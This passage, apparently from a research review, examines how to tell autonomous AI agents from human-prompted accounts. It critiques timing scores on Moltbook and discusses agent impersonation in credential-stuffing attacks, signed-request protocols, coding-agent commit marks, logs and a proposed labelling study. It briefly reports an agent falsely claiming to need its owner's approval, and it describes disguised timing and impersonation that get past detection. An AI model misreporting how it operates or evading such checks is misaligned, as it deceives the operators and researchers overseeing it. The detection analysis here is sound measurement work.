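Irregular timing can have causes other than human prompting, so Li looked for further signs of prompting. Li searched posts for promotional language, phrases suggesting a completed task, and forced talk about being an AI. Li also examined the X accounts of the agents' owners, including how many followers they had. Neither signal had a statistically significant association with timing. Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both.

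Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture independent dimensions of an agent's behaviour. But Li had introduced content and ownership as signals that "should correlate with human influence". If timing and content both reveal human prompting, even imperfectly, accounts that look human by one measure should look human by the other more often than by chance.

If two signals make independent mistakes and show no association, at least one of them must be no better than guessing. It may be the wording check, since a person can prompt an agent to write almost anything, or it may be timing. Either way, the signals do not confirm a single label.

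Li reports one link between timing and content. Groups of similar posts that came mostly from irregular accounts sounded less natural, scoring 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for groups that leaned towards regular accounts. This is weak evidence of human prompting, because spam from an erratic script could produce the same difference.

### The shutdown test

Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for 44 hours by Li's account, and restarted on 3 February with every agent's login key reset. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts.

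The comparison figure is puzzling because Li reports that 54.8% of accounts overall are human-influenced, which would make the difference 33 percentage points instead of 51.

An early return is also hard to interpret. Since the reset applied to every agent, somebody had to reconnect each one. An agent that came back quickly had an attentive owner, but that owner may have left it to write all its own posts. Li also says in one place that human-operated agents returned first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged". The restart can't validate the method if either order counts as support.

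The most serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes an agent's timing irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours whenever the site is up, and its record contains 19 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours spanning the shutdown. The mean gap is (19 × 4 + 44) / 20 = 6 hours. Nineteen gaps are 2 hours below the mean and one is 38 hours above it, so the variance is (19 × 2² + 38²) / 20 = 76. The standard deviation is therefore about 8.7 hours, and the score is 8.7 / 6 = 1.45, which classifies the agent as human-influenced even though it kept to its schedule whenever it could post.

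A longer record doesn't solve this. If the agent had posted every four hours for all fourteen days of Li's study except during the shutdown, it would have 73 regular gaps and still score 1.02. An agent posting every two hours would score 1.5.

In the methods section, Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the gap left by the shutdown. If the calculation followed that description, every agent with a strict four-hour schedule that posted before and after the shutdown was labelled human-influenced. The test is then partly circular, because accounts that posted before the shutdown and returned just after it all have a long gap in their records, while accounts that posted only before or only after it don't. Early returners would look more irregular than other accounts even if nobody had prompted any of them.

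Li also scored accounts over shorter periods. The share that counted as autonomous was 47.9% from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. We would expect this if the shutdown had raised the scores, although short periods also leave less time for irregularity to appear. The shutdown can't be the whole explanation, because only 9.2% counted as autonomous from 30 January to 2 February.

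Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are 68 hours apart, which would raise the score in the example to 1.94. A start one day later would give 44 hours. But *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes Moltbook posts from 1 and 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around those dates. Some agents evidently kept posting during part of the time when Li says the site was offline.

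A better test would score each account only on its posts from before the shutdown, then compare accounts that returned early with those that returned late.

### What irregular timing can mean

Lewis accepts that strict regularity can show that an account is automated, since hardly anyone would post exactly on the hour, day and night, for a week. But irregularity, which Lewis calls "only evidential," doesn't prove that a human is posting. An agent may wake off schedule because another agent mentioned it, or because the site rejected a request and the agent retried later. Its owner's laptop may shut down, or the owner may run out of paid model use. The agent may also wake on time and decide not to post.

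The effect of some of these on Li's score is easy to calculate:

| Pattern of posts | Score | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts every four hours | 0 | autonomous |
| Agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | ambiguous |
| Agent posts every four hours, with one 44-hour shutdown in 20 gaps | 1.45 | human-influenced |
| Agent posts every four hours for 40 hours, then every half hour for 40 hours | 1.24 | human-influenced |
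| Person writes all the posts, and software sends one every four hours | 0 | autonomous |

An agent that chooses at random whether to post on each visit scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. If it stays silent more often than that, it falls outside Li's autonomous group, even though deciding when to stay silent is arguably part of being autonomous.

The schedule could change too, so an agent that followed each change exactly could still look irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote a version of Moltbook's instructions under which agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. They identified six changes to the instruction files between 27 January and 9 March.

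Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same measure as Li but drew the opposite conclusion from high scores. Of the 100 busiest accounts still active near the end of their data, 99 had irregular timing. The team took this irregularity as strong evidence of automation because the accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The busiest account had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them.

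The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Li counted only posts and looked for human intervention, while Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and looked for automation. A high score could come from either a person who prompts an agent now and then or a script that works in batches. The length of the shortest gaps is better evidence of automation, but Li's method discards gaps of less than a second.

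Lewis used such gaps to identify automated agents. One, eudaemon_0, posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 19% of the gaps between them were under a second. Two of its comments, each over 700 characters long, appeared less than a millisecond apart, so nobody was typing them by hand. Yet eudaemon_0 later failed a challenge that Moltbook had introduced to check that accounts were AI, and the site briefly suspended it, much as a CAPTCHA can wrongly reject a person.

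Machine signatures like these show that software sent the comments, and the volume makes it very unlikely that a person wrote them all. But the owner could still have told the agent what to argue, so Lewis slightly overstates the evidence in saying that the signatures rule out human puppeteering.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. For each theme, Li searched for the earliest post with certain keywords and looked up its author's timing score. Three of the authors posted irregularly, one was in the ambiguous range, and Li couldn't classify the other two by timing.

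That result is weaker than it sounds because few accounts counted as autonomous. Four accounts picked at random from those Li scored would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones.

Li also measured how far each theme declined after the restart, reasoning that themes which depended on people would fade. Posts hostile to humans declined most, from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. But talk of "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency. A steep decline therefore doesn't by itself show that humans prompted a theme. Some themes may have declined because they were no longer new.

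The consciousness theme shows how much the two kinds of timing evidence can differ. Li traces the theme to an irregular account's post about "error correction" in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers the post consistent with careful human composition. That description fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent called Dominus that Lewis cites. On the night of that post, Dominus published two comments 0.43 seconds apart, the second 601 characters long. If this is the same account, software was clearly posting for it, though its owner may still have chosen the subject.

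### Whether anyone can attribute a single post

The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and concluded that attribution was "fundamentally ambiguous". Li objects that the institute treated the difficulty of attribution as a conclusion.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, give an argument for the institute's view. If an agent posts some thoughts about memory at noon, its owner may have given it only a general personality, or may have told it that morning to make that post at that time. The text, time and replies would be the same in both cases, and outsiders can't see the instructions. The team concludes that nobody can tell from public information whether an individual post was autonomous or directed.

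They allow one partial exception. If an agent comments on a news event sooner than a person could have read about it and typed an instruction, the comment is more likely to be autonomous. A slow reaction doesn't prove that a person was involved, because an agent may not check the site for hours.

By this argument, no label can be certain, but timing can still make one more or less probable, especially for an account with a long record. It would be unreasonable to think that an owner dictated all 6,224 of eudaemon_0's comments, although it is possible in principle. To estimate how probable a label is, researchers need accounts whose status they already know, and Li acknowledges having none.

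### What the owners said

Most later studies had no such labels either. Cha and Kim say in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) that they could not verify that all the accounts were non-human. They treat the busiest account, which posted every 3.4 minutes for 15 days, as evidence of automation, but they don't label accounts. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) covers nearly the same days as Li's study and describes most agents as operating autonomously.

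Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, whose agents' posts ranged from typical to highly novel, and surveyed 53 owners whose agents ranked in the top half for how much their output differed from that of other agents. Of the 53, 50 had changed their agent's set-up, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. These agents were under continuing human influence even if they wrote every post themselves, so a yes/no label would not show how automated they were.

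The interviews also show why asking the agent is not enough. One agent said it could not post replies without its owner's approval. The owner told the researchers that there was no such step and that the agent posted and replied automatically every three hours. Another agent said that its owner set a promotional strategy and warned it when its posts began to look automated, but that it chose the wording itself.

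Lai and colleagues used a different measure of regularity to select agents that ran on a schedule. They took the logarithm of each gap and calculated the median distance from the middle value, so one long gap hardly affects the score. The agent with 19 four-hour gaps and a shutdown would score 0, meaning perfectly regular. Among 38,199 accounts that had at least ten posts or comments and met the team's other requirements, 30,076 (79%) passed this test.

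That share is no more reliable than Li's 15.3% as an estimate of how many agents were autonomous. The team accepted scores up to 1.0, but posts at random times would typically score about 0.77 if the score uses natural logarithms, so an account could pass without following any schedule. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from the rules for classifying accounts, though the studies also cover different accounts and periods.

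Lai and colleagues didn't compare the owners' answers with Li's labels. They note that Moltbook does not record whether an owner drafted or edited a post, so even the site's own data might not show which agents are automated, and researchers would need logs from the people running the agents. Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents a person is prompting. Such an experiment should include agents left alone on a schedule, agents prompted by hand, and people who write posts in advance for software to send every four hours, a group that Li's method would label autonomous.

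## Labels taken from records instead of appearance

A record such as a login history or a signed request can show that an account is automated even if everything it does looks human. But each kind of record covers only some accounts, and the most informative records belong to companies that have little reason to share them.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
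| Suspension | the platform decided that the account broke a rule | bots that keep to the rules or escape notice | anyone |
| Purchase of fake activity | the account is for hire | operators who don't sell | a researcher with a small budget |
| Trap | the account or visitor took the bait | agents that ignore the bait | whoever sets it |
| Self-declaration | someone chose to declare automation | undeclared agents | anyone |
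| Signed request | the holder of a published key signed it | agents that don't sign | the website |
| Operator's log | what people told the software and what it did | operators who refuse | the operator |
| Model provider's log | a model produced certain text | who posted the text, and models run elsewhere | the provider |
| Proof of personhood | a person obtained a credential | people without one | a website that supports it |

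### Suspended, bought and trapped accounts

Suspensions are a poor guide to automation, because platforms also suspend human spammers and allow some useful bots. A researcher who relied on suspensions would have counted more than nine in ten of the Rome candidate's bots as human. The label also depends on when the researcher checks, because a platform has had little time to suspend an account created last week.

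Buying fake activity gives researchers a more reliable label. If a researcher buys 100 likes and 100 accounts deliver them, those accounts are for hire. But this doesn't show that software runs them, since the traders on VKontakte also sold likes from real people. This method also misses agents whose operators use them only for their own purposes.

A trap is bait that people have little reason to take. The decoy accounts that supplied BotOrNot's first training data caught spammers, but an agent that posts about local birds might never interact with one. A website can hide bait in a page's code, like the misleading labels in Kang and colleagues' quiz. A visitor who follows such labels is probably not reading the screen. But blind people's screen readers also rely on the code, so a public site using this trap would label some disabled visitors as bots.

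### Declared agents and impostors

People seldom gain anything by pretending to be software, so visitors that declare themselves automated usually are. The agent name they give is less reliable, because attackers can benefit from impersonating an agent that websites trust.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from the security company Cequence. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, a practice called credential stuffing.

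The attack produced about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week. A combined count by agent name would have been about 60% fake. Labeling the attackers' visits "automated" would still have been correct, but labeling them "agent acting for a customer" would have been wrong.

Other reports suggest this was not an isolated case. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* reports that one attacker posed as 32 different AI bots. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility* (2026) cites an analysis by another security company, DataDome, which found millions of fraudulent requests sent under the names of agents such as ChatGPT.

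Disclosure laws, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's bot law, can make declarations more common. But California's law covers only bots that try to influence sales or votes. The birdwatching agent does neither, so it could post in California without a label. Neither law gives researchers a list of agents to check accounts against.

Platforms can also label automated accounts, but the value of a label depends on its source. The label is a self-declaration if the operator ticked a box, but it comes from records if the platform examined how the account logs in and posts. When labels come from records, the absence of a label is also more informative.

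### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a website check the name an agent gives. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent lists what it will sign. The list includes the website it is visiting, the address of its public key, and the times when the signature was created and will expire.
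3. The agent uses the private key to calculate a signature from these details. It sends the signature, the list and the address of the public key along with the request.
4. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it fetched earlier.
5. The website checks the signature against the key and the signed details. If anyone has changed those details, or signed them with another key, the check fails.

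The marketplace's attackers could copy an agent's name, but they couldn't have produced its signature without its private key. A valid signature proves only that someone holding the key signed those details. Meunier and Major explain that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An attacker can register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The website also has to know that a particular address belongs to OpenAI before it can label a visitor ChatGPT Agent, for example.

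Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the website's name, it works for any page on that site until it expires. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meunier and Major recommend having signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A signature also doesn't show that software chose every action. If a service lets customers take over its remote browser to type a password, their requests may carry the same signature as the agent's.

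The protocol is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted it on 1 September 2026, when companies were already using it. Rijo lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore among the services that sign requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Shopify among the companies that support the protocol. Visa and Mastercard have built payment systems for agents on the same foundation.

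Adoption is still partial even among companies that sign. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of its agents' requests, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well. Meta began signing a small number of requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October 2026, according to a DataDome researcher quoted in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Meta had not announced the change.

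One signature can cover thousands of customers who use the same agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem this causes for site operators, who can identify the agent but not the person behind it. To stop one abusive customer, they may have to block all of them. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one customer, lets a site act on that customer's account alone. Researchers could use such a code to label accounts separately instead of treating all of an agent's traffic as one visitor.

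### What a missing signature shows

Meunier and Major warn that a website learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, which is almost true at present. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions seen by the security company Arkose Labs from July to September 2026 included no verified identity.

Suppose 100 of a website's 1,000 sessions come from agents, and people never sign. If 2.3% of the agents identify themselves by signing, about 98 agents remain among the 998 unsigned sessions. An unsigned session then has a 9.8% chance of coming from an agent, barely below the 10% for all sessions. If 90% of agents signed, the chance would fall to 1.1%, and a missing signature would be fairly good evidence that a session came from a person. But the agents that still didn't sign would include those whose operators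 most wanted to hide them.

The 97.7% depends on Arkose's own detector, so the figure leaves out agents that the detector mistook for people and includes people that it mistook for agents.

Pogorelec also describes a genuine agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, Cequence saw new automated traffic at a large telecom company. This traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in, reviewed bills and put phones and other devices in shopping carts.

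The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt a new browser version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. The sudden change suggests that one operator was updating a fleet of browsers. This is strong evidence about the traffic as a whole, but it wouldn't distinguish a single agent from customers who updated promptly. The link to a particular product also appears to rest on the launch date, since Pogorelec mentions no confirmation from the operator.

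### The marks that coding agents leave

Coding agents often leave a record of their work by default. Programmers save changes to software as "commits", and many agents add their name to each commit they help to write.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for four kinds of marks: an agent's own account, a phrase in the commit message, a tag added to the programmer's name, and a configuration file. The number of matches for an agent depended heavily on the kind of mark. In data up to December 2024, 28,909 projects had a configuration file for the agent Cursor, but no commits were marked as Cursor's. Another agent, Aider, had only four configuration files but had marked 25,215 commits.

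The team found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to October 2025. A search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Most of the rest had an identifying phrase in the commit message, such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

The overlap between the two searches gives a rough idea of how many commits both missed. The message search also found 21,971 of the 28,154 commits from the agent's account, or 78%. If it found 78% of all of Claude Code's commits, the true total would be about 1.08 million. This assumes the two marks are independent, but a programmer who hides one may well hide the other, so the true total could be much higher.

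Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives an estimate of 15% to 19% for October 2025. Use has probably grown, but changes in the marks that agents leave in commits can also affect the count, and Robbes and colleagues point out that programmers can turn these marks off.

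These figures also don't show how much of the code agents wrote. A project can count as an adopter with just one marked commit or configuration file, and a person may have written most of a commit that names an agent as co-author. The marks are good evidence that an agent took part, though their absence is only weak evidence that a person worked alone.

### Operators' and model providers' logs

An operator's log can record each instruction, each reply from the model and each action. The birdwatching agent's log would contain one instruction followed by months of posts. If a person writes twenty posts on Sunday and schedules them, the log would show that a person wrote the text and software sent it. Logs could also settle many of the disputed cases on Moltbook, where the public record doesn't show who told an agent what to write.

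The operator decides whether to share the log and could edit it first. Operators who agree to share are probably less likely to be hiding something, so a dataset built from volunteers will contain few deceptive agents. A dataset of agents caught through their operators' mistakes has much the same weakness.

A model provider could search its own logs for the text of a suspicious post. A match would be strong evidence that the model wrote the post, but a person might have copied the text from a chat window and posted it. If the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the provider has no log to search. Searching logs also exposes private conversations, so it would be safer for the provider to do the search itself and release only whether it found a match.

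A platform's records can show whether posts arrived through its app, its website or a programming interface. They are less useful when an agent works in its owner's browser. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that a service may then see only an ordinary logged-in customer.

### Proof that a person is present

Proof of personhood verifies people instead of detecting bots. It gives people a credential that software can't obtain on its own. An issuer might check an identity document or scan part of the body, and the person would then show the credential to websites.

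Cloudflare has a related proposal called PACT, which Google, Shopify and browser makers are backing (Montti, 2026, *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*). *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) describes a protocol to verify legitimate access by both people and AI agents. If both can get the same kind of approval, the approval alone won't show whether a visitor is a person or an agent.

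The main objection to personhood credentials is that they could let websites track people. If a credential looks the same everywhere, websites can combine their records of what its owner does. Meunier and Major raise the same concern about signing keys, and warn that a key tied to one person exposes personal information. The issuer can make the credential look different on each site, but then it is harder to notice when someone has lent it to many agents. People who can't get a credential or don't want one would also suffer if websites treated them as bots.

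Even a perfect credential shows only that a person obtained it, not that the person is the one using it. The agent at the telecom company completed multi-factor authentication, the extra login check that often involves a code sent to a phone. The customers had presumably approved the login or given the agent access to their codes. Loosemore recommends asking the person to confirm again before anything important or irreversible. This confirmation can show that a person approved a payment, although software may have done everything before that.

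### A study of 1,000 accounts

A team that wants to label 1,000 social media accounts could use records to measure how well annotators and detectors work, then apply both to accounts without records.

A team might define an account as automated if software carried out most of its actions over the past 90 days. It would separately record who chose the topics and who wrote the text, so that a person who schedules posts isn't grouped with an agent working alone.

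To add accounts with known labels, the team runs 100 agents and recruits 200 people. It mixes their accounts with 700 drawn at random from the platform. The people should include some who schedule posts, polish their writing with AI or write in a second language. The known accounts should also be as old and active as the others. If they were all new, a detector could learn to recognise the study's accounts instead of automation. The agents need approval from an ethics board and the platform, and should stick to harmless subjects, because other users may reply to them.

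The team has annotators and detectors label all 1,000 accounts as "automated", "human" or "unknown", without revealing which accounts it added or how many are agents. To test for shared mistakes, the team also counts how many of the 100 agents both the annotators and the detectors miss.

**Measure the errors by type of agent.** Suppose the annotators' labels for the 100 agents are:

| Type of agent (25 of each) | Automated | Human | Unknown | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
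|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says in its profile that it is automated | 24 | 0 | 1 | 96% (80–99%) |
| Runs with default settings | 18 | 4 | 3 | 72% (52–86%) |
| Has an invented personality | 12 | 8 | 5 | 48% (30–67%) |
| Has an invented personality and disguised timing | 6 | 13 | 6 | 24% (11–43%) |
| All agents | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% (50–70%) |

The annotators recognised 60 of the 100 agents, so their sensitivity is 0.60. The standard error is the square root of 0.60 × 0.40 / 100, or about 0.049, and the 95% interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.50 to 0.70. Leaving out the 15 unknowns would raise the sensitivity to 60/85, or about 0.71, although the number of agents recognised would still be 60.

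The interval allows for chance in a sample of 100, but not for a different mix of agents. If 70% of the agents on the platform had an invented personality and disguised timing, and each of the other types made up 10%, sensitivity would be about 0.38, well outside the interval. Agents of a type the team never ran could be even harder to recognise.

The mix of agents also affects the estimate for the 700 other accounts. Suppose the annotators label 14% of these accounts as automated and wrongly label 6% of the known humans as automated. After correction for labeling errors, the estimated share of bots is 15% if sensitivity is 0.60 and 25% if it is 0.38.

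The team checks a random 100 of the 700 accounts against records, including accounts that nobody suspects of being automated. It asks the owners and the platform for evidence of who or what runs each account. The platform could answer "automated" or "human" without sharing private data.

Suppose records show whether 40 of the 100 accounts are automated, and four of them are. The other 60 could all be human or all be automated, so the team should report the share of bots in the subsample as between 4% and 64%. Reporting four out of 40, or 10%, would assume that accounts without records are automated at the same rate as the rest. The team can narrow the range by obtaining more records, starting with the accounts whose owners didn't reply.
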